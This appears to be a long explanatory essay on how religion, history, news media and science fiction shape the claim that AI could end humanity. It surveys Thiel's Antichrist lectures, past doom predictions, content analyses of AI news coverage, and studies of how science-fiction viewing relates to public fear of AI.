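A few Christian writers mean the demonic language literally. In *Living in Wonder* (2024), the American writer Rod Dreher, an Orthodox Christian, suggests that AI may work like a high-tech Ouija board, through which evil spirits could reach people. The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, also Orthodox, has raised a similar possibility. Better engineering or a safety law could in principle deal with the danger Musk compared to a demon. If Dreher is right, neither would help, because the danger would come from spirits that programmers couldn't find by inspecting the software.

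### Thiel's Antichrist

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before Christ returns. Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, applies the idea to people who want to stop or tightly regulate technology. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and recordings leaked. SpaceDaily quotes him as saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

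Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes Thiel's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety, and who cites dangers such as AI, climate change and nuclear war to justify power over the whole world. In this account, AI safety researchers are the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who help to create the necessary treaties and regulators without knowing whom they serve. The campaign against dangerous AI is therefore the sign of the end times, and the AI itself is not the enemy.

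It is unclear how literally Thiel means this. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, he described the Antichrist as "a type", with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier cases. The Advocate reports his view that people can take the Bible "seriously without taking it completely literally". He could therefore believe that such figures recur without believing that Yudkowsky or Thunberg is the one in the prophecy.

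Thiel argues, in part, that frightened people might hand power to a world government they could never remove. That argument doesn't depend on theology, and researchers on existential risk have had the same worry. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed a repressive global regime among the dangers. But Thiel's religious language also casts regulators as servants of the Antichrist, an accusation that is difficult to answer. Lichtenberg points out that once regulators are seen this way, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. He also notes that Thiel's description of the enemy closely matches the people who would constrain Thiel's businesses, though he accepts that the theology may be sincere. Thiel's financial interests are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

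Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. The Catholic universities first linked to the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that Father Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the plan to a "theological regime change".

Pope Leo XIV also uses biblical images for AI, but he emphasises human choices. He devoted much of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching), to the technology in May 2026. *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel's techno-political empire?* (Colsy, 2026) summarises its central contrast as a choice between building another Tower of Babel, the biblical monument to human pride, and following Nehemiah, who organised the people of Jerusalem to rebuild their city. A headline on Fortune's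 *Religion* page quotes Leo as calling AI an "instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The language is severe, but an instrument has no will of its own, so the blame falls on whoever uses it. Thiel objected within weeks. *Pope Leo XIV, Peter Thiel, and the Future of Humanity* (Bär, 2026) quotes him as saying that the pope was working for the Chinese Communists, because moral authorities such as the Vatican were slowing the West in a race with China.

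### Earlier ends of the world

Many critics of AI warnings compare them with earlier predictions of disaster, most of which did not come true. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) gives the fullest version of this comparison. He dates popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 1600s, and Europe recovered.

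Nuclear weapons came next. People first feared the explosions, then worldwide fallout, and in the 1980s a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that the world could run out of resources or be overwhelmed by pollution. Landau-Taylor sees AI as the latest in this series. He argues that each time, careful thinkers describe something that could happen in principle, and popularisers then drop the caveats and turn it into a vivid story about the next decade or two.

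Some critics attribute fear of AI to the state of society. In *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), Lewis wrote that early robot dystopias drew on the slaughter of the world wars and on totalitarian rule, while today's fears reflect a loss of faith in people's ability to control events. That might explain why the idea appeals to people, but it doesn't rebut the argument that AI is dangerous. Lewis also relied on the claim that ChatGPT could only regurgitate language without understanding it, which is a poor description of current systems.

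Nuclear war was a real danger, so the resemblance between AI warnings and nuclear warnings can't show that the threat from AI is imaginary. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Yet it accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, and suggests that this threat became the model for later, imaginary ones. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly through luck. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

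Landau-Taylor would reply that even a full nuclear war would not have ended civilisation. He argues that nuclear winter models have made poor predictions, for example about the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991, which did not rise as high as predicted. Climate scientists still disagree about nuclear winter. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Landau-Taylor accepts that a nuclear war could kill a hundred million, so the fear of nuclear war was well founded even if the predicted scale was wrong.

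Some predictions also fail because people act on them. Landau-Taylor notes that governments made industry filter its waste and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would crash because their software stored the year as two digits and would read "00" as 1900. Programmers spent years fixing the fault, and very little went wrong on the day. But countries that did much less also had few problems, so it's hard to know how bad things would have been without the repairs.

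The historical record can only contain failed predictions of human extinction, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be here to count one that had come true. The record is more useful against dated predictions of lesser disasters, such as Ehrlich's famines, because people would have survived to see those come true.

Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He observes that the public gives an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the argument. Public fear can therefore fade while the danger remains. Fewer people worry about nuclear war now than during the Cold War, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of nuclear warheads.

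## How do news media report the claim that AI could end humanity?

Extinction is a minor subject in news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Judging by its figures, about 3 percent of the articles reported a threat to humanity's existence. Articles about other dangers of AI are much more common, and their number rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

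The technology writer Karl Bode complained in September 2026 that the press had spent weeks telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone (Bode, 2026, *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*). Technologists have made similar complaints for years. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who say in private that reporters are obsessed with killer robots, but the article itself criticizes coverage for often accepting claims about AI uncritically and adding to the hype.

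### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest detailed record comes from Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and pulled out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic about AI and marked any hopes or fears from a fixed list that appeared in it.

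Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of AI began to climb steeply in 2009, and the number of both kinds of article rose with it. The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period, but the subject was still uncommon, with only 231 mentions in total.

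Some of those mentions are probably mistakes. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the ticked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two ticks would have removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the real cases. Their definition of loss of control also gave Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples, so a worker could have ticked it for a film review. But the same rules applied to every year, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

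*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study by Garvey and Maskal, who also found that most reporting on AI before ChatGPT was positive. They examined coverage from 1956 to 2018 in outlets that included Reuters and the Associated Press.

### What changed after ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. To study what most people read, they excluded paywalled newspapers and used 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They collected 5,846 articles, and the monthly average rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

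Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the type of situation a word refers to and the part each participant plays in it. If a sentence says that artists are warning people about AI images, the program labels it as a warning, with the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. They picked out 19 types of situation connected with danger, such as warnings, attacks and thefts. At least one of these types appeared in 37.7 percent of articles before ChatGPT's release and 44.8 percent afterwards. Warnings increased most, to about three times their earlier share.

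A sentence about danger does not always present AI as the cause. For example, a sentence about software that catches fraudsters also mentions a crime. Two of the researchers therefore independently sorted 400 of these sentences, 200 from each period. The table gives each researcher's counts.

| What the sentence was about | Before ChatGPT (of 200) | After ChatGPT (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a source of danger, all kinds | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |
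| Danger to humanity, such as extinction | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Jobs | 6 and 5 | 11 and 16 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |

After ChatGPT's release, sentences about danger to humanity became more common, but sentences about other dangers increased faster. As a result, danger to humanity fell from about a third of the sentences in which AI was the threat to about a quarter. The largest group of sentences mentioned "AI risks" or something similar without specifying the risks. A reader might take such a phrase to mean extinction, cheating on exams, or no specific danger.

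The growth in AI coverage also helps explain why people feel surrounded by doom. Ryazanov and colleagues looked for articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. These made up about 1.9 percent of AI coverage in both periods, but their number rose from 15 to 100, so someone who follows the news would have seen many more of them.

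### How much of the news is about extinction?

Allaham and colleagues had too many articles to read, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to list every harm that each article attributed to AI. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, or 38 percent of them, and then sorted the harms into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
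|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as lost jobs or election deception | 50.6% |
| Violations of law and rights, such as loss of privacy or discrimination | 32.9% |
| Effects on the mind, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

The 7.2 percent comes to roughly 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all 42,853. Even this may overstate coverage of extinction, because the category also included wars and cyber conflicts that might follow a loss of control.

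When Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 harms, they found that it had put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. They kept only categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases people had found. If it missed three in ten of the existential threats and never labelled anything as one by mistake, the true figure would be about 4 percent of all articles. They also could not access roughly three-quarters of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls and dead links, so the count is weak evidence about newspapers that charge for access.

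News media rarely cover existential threats from AI, and how often they do varies by region and politics. These threats appeared in 9 percent of the European and Middle Eastern articles that reported any harm, and were rarest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned them somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, looked more closely at American outlets. When writing about the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets concentrated on machines that might wipe out humanity or escape its control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Two Americans who have both read about AI safety could therefore have quite different dangers in mind. However, the evidence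 for this contrast is thin, because it rests on examples rather than a count and the sample contained only about 460 articles from outlets rated as right-leaning.

Studies of tone and subject matter are consistent with the counts. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. The European Commission's research service found that mainstream coverage was mostly positive and stressed growth and innovation, while unverified sources were more alarmist (JRC, 2025). The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found less positive coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. Their journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but more critical than people had assumed.

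The belief that AI news in these years was "mostly doom" is wrong by a wide margin if doom means the end of humanity, but closer to the truth if it means any bad news about AI. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues classed 46 percent of news articles about generative AI as negative, according to Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from one co-author's university. Negative articles can be about harms far short of extinction, such as a faked video of a politician.

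None of these counts covers autumn 2026, when Bode was writing, so his complaint about those weeks could be correct. Warnings from inside the AI companies were prominent news by then. But much of what journalists published about extinction that season argued against the idea. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called the warnings a distraction, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea a story imposed by the industry. A program that counts articles about extinction might well include both, along with Bode's own.

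### Who is arguing what?

Researchers have to look at what articles argue as well as what they mention to tell warnings from rebuttals. Gilardi and colleagues identify four narratives about generative AI.

- The existential risk narrative is that future systems could escape human control, with results that might include extinction.
- The effective accelerationist narrative is that AI should advance quickly, because it will solve global problems and its risks are minimal.
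- The immediate risks narrative is that deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access deserve priority over speculative long-term dangers.
- The balanced narrative is that governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

Gilardi and colleagues suspect that each narrative may serve commercial or political interests, and they warn that a dominant one could skew research and policy. They don't show that this has happened, and mostly call for others to investigate.

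In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a program to find groups of words with related meanings in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter users. They did not start with a list of narratives. They also interviewed AI professionals, in 57 sessions, about what the resulting topics meant to them.

One of the Twitter topics was plainly about extinction, with words such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". Newspapers gave more space than Twitter to devices such as smart speakers, and their closest topics to extinction were less direct. One, which Anthis and colleagues labelled "Dystopia", consisted almost entirely of terms for science fiction, and another mixed "doomsday" with autonomous weapons and the names of campaigns. This suggests that newspapers often used the vocabulary of fiction when they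 mentioned the end of the world. But the researchers chose the labels themselves and published only a selection of their topics, so a topic missing from their list wasn't necessarily ignored by newspapers.

Discourse analysis is a slower method in which a researcher reads fewer texts, more closely, to see whose views they present and what assumptions they rely on. Horvathova set out to study British news this way in a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, asking how the coverage portrayed AI as a threat to human existence and who was promoting that portrayal. Because it is a master's thesis, it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about the British press.

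Close reading can catch differences in wording that a count of extinction stories would miss. "Scientists warn that AI could end humanity" implies that the danger is real and the scientists have noticed it, while "Scientists claim that AI could end humanity" invites doubt. The threefold rise in warnings that Ryazanov and colleagues measured may therefore mean that journalists had come to treat the speakers as credible, although "warn" is also a short word that suits headlines.

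### How a story comes to look like science fiction

A sober report can look like science fiction because of its headline, its picture, a comparison with a film or the people it quotes. A front-page *New York Times* story about AI from July 2009 had several of these features. It reported that a group of computer scientists had met at Asilomar in California to discuss "limits on research that might lead to loss of human control" over systems ranging from weapons to programs that chat with customers on the phone.

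The headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" emphasized the part of a discussion among researchers that sounded most like a film. According to the article, the researchers generally discounted the possibility of a superintelligence, and many of their worries were about nearer problems such as lost jobs.

The article also said the researchers agreed that we were a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This was accurate and meant to reassure, but it gave readers HAL as a standard for judging real machines, and anyone who skimmed the page might have remembered HAL and forgotten the denial. Explaining loss of control without HAL takes a journalist more space.

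The story quoted working computer scientists, which made it harder to dismiss. Eric Horvitz, one of the meeting's leaders, later co-wrote the study of the *Times* with Fast. Their study uses this article as an example of the growing fear of losing control of AI.

Journalists often rely on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on thirty years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to such experts, and only 6 percent of the experts were women. After ChatGPT's release, company bosses and politicians also appeared more often. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* argues that such repetition narrows what the public and policymakers think AI is. Relying on so few people also means that coverage of extinction could change if a handful of them change their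 minds, whether or not most researchers agree.

The Reuters Institute and the Royal Society's workshops both mention articles illustrated with a still from the *Terminator* films. Even an article that criticizes apocalyptic reporting can carry an apocalyptic picture. Bode's has "End Of The World" in its headline and, at the top, a stock photograph whose web address includes the encoded search term used to find it, "apocalypse". The picture fits the article's subject, but a person scrolling past would see one more piece about the end of the world.

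Ordinary verbs can also make software sound like a character. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a set of notes on a study of news coverage, reports that 45.5 percent of articles about language models presented them as acting on their own. Only 8.8 percent went further and described them as having something like a mind. So journalists often wrote that a chatbot did things, but seldom gave it the wants or beliefs that a film villain has.

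Nobody knows how common the science-fiction look is across the news. The large counts all covered only text, so they missed the pictures, where the resemblance is often strongest. Some journalists would add that the subject is partly responsible. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the coverage has become a panic, but in it one AI reporter points out that people do not see every transformative technology as a risk to human existence. An accurate report of the claim that AI could end humanity will sound dramatic however carefully an editor presents it.

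### What readers take away

Content analysis cannot show what readers take from an article. A count gives the same weight to a front-page story that millions see and a column that few people read. It also treats articles as if people read them to the end, when many see only a headline and a picture on a phone. Different readers of the 2009 article might have concluded that sensible people were monitoring the problem, that machines were about to take over, or that computer scientists were too influenced by films.

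Fast and Horvitz treated the *New York Times* as a stand-in for public opinion, and took the rise in stories about losing control of AI as a sign that more people believed dangerous AI was possible. To check this, they trained a program on their newspaper paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from the discussion site Reddit. Mentions of losing control rose there too between 2010 and 2015. The posts are better evidence than the newspaper alone because members of the public wrote them. But people on Reddit often discuss what they have just read in the news, and a post that mentions a robot takeover may be a joke. Researchers have to survey an article's readers to find out how it affects their beliefs.

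## Do the stories make people more afraid of AI?

Researchers have found little evidence that apocalyptic stories make the public as a whole more afraid of AI. In some surveys, people who watch a lot of science fiction are more fearful than others, but the films may not be the reason. Researchers have found better evidence that fiction supplies the pictures, most of them grim, that people use when they imagine a future with AI.

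### How a story might frighten people

Cultivation theory is the idea that long exposure to recurring media portrayals shapes what people believe about the world. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s to explain the effects of television. Someone who watches crime dramas every night for years may come to think the streets are more dangerous than they are, even though no single episode persuaded them. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. If it holds for science fiction, people who have watched many films about hostile machines should be more afraid of AI than people who have watched few, and one more film should make little difference.

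Priming works much faster. Reminding people of something just before a question can change their answer, because they judge by whatever is fresh in their minds. Someone who has just thought about the Terminator may judge a military robot more harshly. The effect should fade along with the reminder, so priming alone wouldn't cause lasting fear. It could still matter in politics if reporters mention the same films whenever AI comes up.

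Narrative transportation is the experience of being lost in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that people who were more absorbed in a story tended to form beliefs that matched it, probably because absorbed people are less likely to question what they read or watch. If so, a single gripping film could change a person's view of AI in either direction. *The Terminator* should make an absorbed viewer more wary of robots, and *WALL-E* should make them fonder of robots.

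### The "killer robots" experiment

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, tested these ideas on the policy question of whether to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using film plots to scare people. Young and Carpenter published the results in a journal in 2018 and described them on the political science website Good Authority.

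The survey used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. To test the effect of framing, some people were given questions about "killer robots" and others the same questions with a neutral term. Everyone also said which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. To test priming, half the sample answered the film questions before the questions about weapons, and half after.

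Across the whole sample, people were not significantly more hostile to "killer robots" than to autonomous weapons, or when they had just been thinking about films. Carpenter had already reported that support for a ban stayed the same whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a plain description of the campaign. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". With about 500 people in each half, the test of question order could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would probably have detected a large one.

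The reasons people gave also suggest that films did not cause most of the opposition. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or military objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, who are unlikely to rely on Hollywood for what they know about weapons. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter used interviews to explore whether science fiction influences the campaigners themselves.

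Heavy viewers of science fiction were the exception. They were more likely than other people to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was even stronger when the questions about films came first.

The gap between heavy viewers and everyone else may partly reflect who chooses such films. People who already distrust military technology may seek them out, and people who like thinking about machines may both watch more science fiction and hold firmer views about weapons. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction affects views of AI and robots, reports another result from the experiment: people who had seen frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. Here too, the series may have shaped viewers' opinions, or optimists may prefer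 *Star Trek*.

Self-selection is less likely to explain why question order mattered among heavy viewers, because the order was assigned at random. Being reminded of films seems to have made these viewers think of the dangers of real weapons. But the reminder came moments before the question, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. The effect also appeared in only a small part of the sample, which makes it more likely to be a fluke, so the finding needs to be replicated.

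Opposition to autonomous weapons is an imperfect measure of fear of AI. A soldier may oppose them because nobody could be held responsible for a mistake, yet feel relaxed about every other use of AI. The survey, by the polling company YouGov, also dates from 2013, when few people had used an AI system they could talk to.

### Are science fiction viewers more afraid?

Surveys about AI in general have produced conflicting answers. The clearest link between viewing and fear comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults. Pintér reports that respondents who watched more science fiction expressed more fear of autonomous robots and AI. The link, which cultivation theory predicts, was moderately strong and remained after Liang and Lee accounted for demographic differences. But they asked about viewing and fear at the same time, so they could not tell which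 came first.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with that problem by interviewing people twice. They questioned a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Each time, they asked whether people supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it completely, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

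How much science fiction people watched did not predict their support for AI in March or how that support changed by the autumn. It made a difference only in combination with other habits. The table shows the scores that Brewer and colleagues' statistical model predicted for the second interview.

| Habit | Support among people who don't watch science fiction | Support among regular viewers |
|---|---|---|
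| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology with friends and family became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues speculate that the news, which was mostly positive, made hostile machines seem far-fetched, and that fans talked more about the scarier films because they are more fun to discuss. Combining being a fan with following the news or talking about technology explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's support for AI, so these combinations had a minor influence at most.

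Brewer and colleagues also asked what came to mind first when people thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* series. Thirteen percent described AI as dangerous or out of control, but only 56 people, about 3 percent of the sample, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Hardly anyone mentioned both science fiction and danger, and people who mentioned science fiction were no more opposed to AI than others. People who mentioned the Terminator may just have been naming a famous robot. But the survey gave people only one text box, and many wrote a single word, so it may have missed fears that longer answers would have revealed.

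A person can support research on AI and still be frightened of it, which may be partly why Brewer and colleagues found no overall link where Liang and Lee found one. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked more directly about a takeover. In spring 2020 they surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, using quotas to match the population by age, education and gender. Asked what AI could do, 228 people (19 percent) ticked "take over the world". People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than those who didn't.

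Whether people found the films realistic mattered a little more. Among those who thought entertainment showed AI realistically, 24 percent believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who thought it did not. Nader and colleagues report a statistically significant link, but a standard test on these two groups alone does not rule out chance. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also far more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI and to think they could feel affection for an AI. They seem to have believed in powerful machines generally, whether threatening or lovable.

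Nader and colleagues also ran discussion groups at the University of Texas, where they showed students and staff clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. They imagined a system, brilliant in one way and stupid in another, that would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. This is close to Bostrom's paperclip example, so the participant had not taken the idea from the clips.

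People who watch frightening stories about technology can still be enthusiastic about it. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology for uploading human minds to computers, although the series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds imprisoned and tortured. Viewers who felt more absorbed in science fiction were also more likely to expect people to develop the technology. The survey took place only once and included no questions about fear of AI. Its results may mean that technology enthusiasts seek out science fiction, including horror.

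### Uneasy reactions in Britain

People may dislike what the stories describe whether or not they watch the stories. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people in the UK about eight common narratives about AI, based on the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. The market research company GfK ran the survey for the BBC and weighted the answers to represent the country. According to Pintér, people were most familiar with narratives about automation and about AI becoming more capable than humans. Only two of the eight narratives, a life free of work and a much longer life, caused more excitement than concern.

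Two of the hopes worried people more than they excited them. Many people apparently disliked the idea of machines that fulfil every desire or give their owners power over others, even when it was presented as a promise.

This is good evidence of unease in Britain, but it doesn't show where the unease came from. A warehouse worker may worry about automation because of what has happened at work. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured reactions to the narratives. To find out whether fiction caused those reactions, they would have needed to compare their respondents with people who had not absorbed the same stories.

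### What happens when people watch a film

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, ran an experiment close to the kind needed. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films and questioned them straight afterwards and again about two weeks later. In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), has no robots and is about journalists who interview a man who says he is building a time machine.

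*Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer idea of what a robot carer might do. On a five-point scale, they rated their understanding one point higher than the other group did, and the gap was almost as large two weeks later. But the film did not make them measurably more willing to use such a robot or get one for a relative. Their willingness was 0.16 of a point higher after the film and 0.12 higher two weeks later, and chance could easily produce differences that small.

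Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film had an indirect effect on willingness. Students with a clearer idea of robot carers tended to feel that such robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Since the film made the idea clearer, it should have increased willingness in this way. But the researchers controlled only which film each student saw. A student who already liked robots may have given positive answers throughout, which would link the answers even if none of them caused the others. If the film did increase willingness in this way, another effect must have reduced it by about as much. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of robot care may put some people off.

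The experiment gives little support to the idea that films persuade people by absorbing them. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and those who felt more absorbed were not affected differently. But 56 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. *Robot and Frank* is also a friendly film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might have had a more negative effect. They showed that one film can leave a lasting impression of what a machine is for, but it is still unknown whether a film about extinction leaves a lasting fear.

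Other experiments have used shorter material. Martina Mara and Appel found in 2015 that people who read a brief story about a robot thought the robot was less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it did. A study by James Bingaman and three co-authors, described by Brewer and colleagues, combined short texts about AI with pictures. Support for AI was lowest among people who read about its dangers and saw a menacing machine from a film, such as Skynet, and highest among people who read about its benefits and saw a friendly robot. This suggests that a frightening picture has more effect when the text with it is also negative. But the texts were not fiction, and experiments with factual warnings mainly test how people respond to an argument.

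Studies with weaker designs can produce more alarming results. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Nearly half then said a technological takeover was realistic. But the researchers did not report what the students thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

Pintér's review found few experiments on the effects of science fiction and a lack of studies that follow people for years. Long studies would matter most for testing cultivation, which is supposed to be slow. It is also hard to find non-viewers for comparison. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 poll in which only 19 percent of Americans had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

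Neither a frightening label nor a reminder of films made most people more hostile to autonomous weapons, which is evidence against a large, immediate effect on the general public. But a century of stories about robots may have slowly made almost everyone slightly warier of AI, and a survey comparing people who watch more science fiction with people who watch less could miss that effect entirely. The claim that films have frightened the public into irrational opposition to AI goes well beyond what researchers have measured.

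### The imagination gap

A story can also influence people without frightening them, by giving them something to imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. (Pinter also wrote the Hungarian review.) They asked the students to describe a bad future with AI and robots and a good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected. A survey question about fear usually doesn't separate what people can imagine from what they expect, and a person may be able to picture a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

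Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up themselves. About a third of the students used a title as shorthand. When asked to describe a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students who avoided the films had picked up the plots from friends and online jokes, which is one more reason why comparing viewers with non-viewers may understate the influence of fiction.

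The students usually thought the films took a real problem and greatly exaggerated it, though six said science fiction was completely unrealistic and two said it was highly realistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so unfairly negative, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. Students who thought the most drastic outcomes were possible typically placed them 100 to 200 years away.

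That distance may explain how people can imagine disaster vividly without being very afraid. A 20-year-old who expects a robot uprising in 150 years has no personal reason to worry about it. Researchers who warn about extinction often have a much shorter period in mind. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, for example, was for the next decade. So a student and a researcher could agree that AI might destroy humanity but disagree about whether anyone needs to act now.

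The students found good futures much harder to describe than bad ones, which included wars, dictatorships and people reduced to uselessness. They hoped AI would cure diseases or take over dangerous jobs, but their answers were usually short and vague. The most common theme was ease, with robots doing the cooking, cleaning and washing up in a world otherwise much like the present. Only a few students used a positive example from fiction, such as *Star Wars* or *Her*.

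Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap", which they define as a consistent imbalance in people's ability to imagine and describe bad and good futures. They attribute it to how widely dystopian stories circulate. A student describing a bad future can borrow a complete plot from a film, but few films offer one for a good future, so the student has to invent it.

More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect some of these students of wishful thinking, after comparing their claims with how fully each had described the two futures. One student said the good future was easier to imagine partly because he wanted it to happen.

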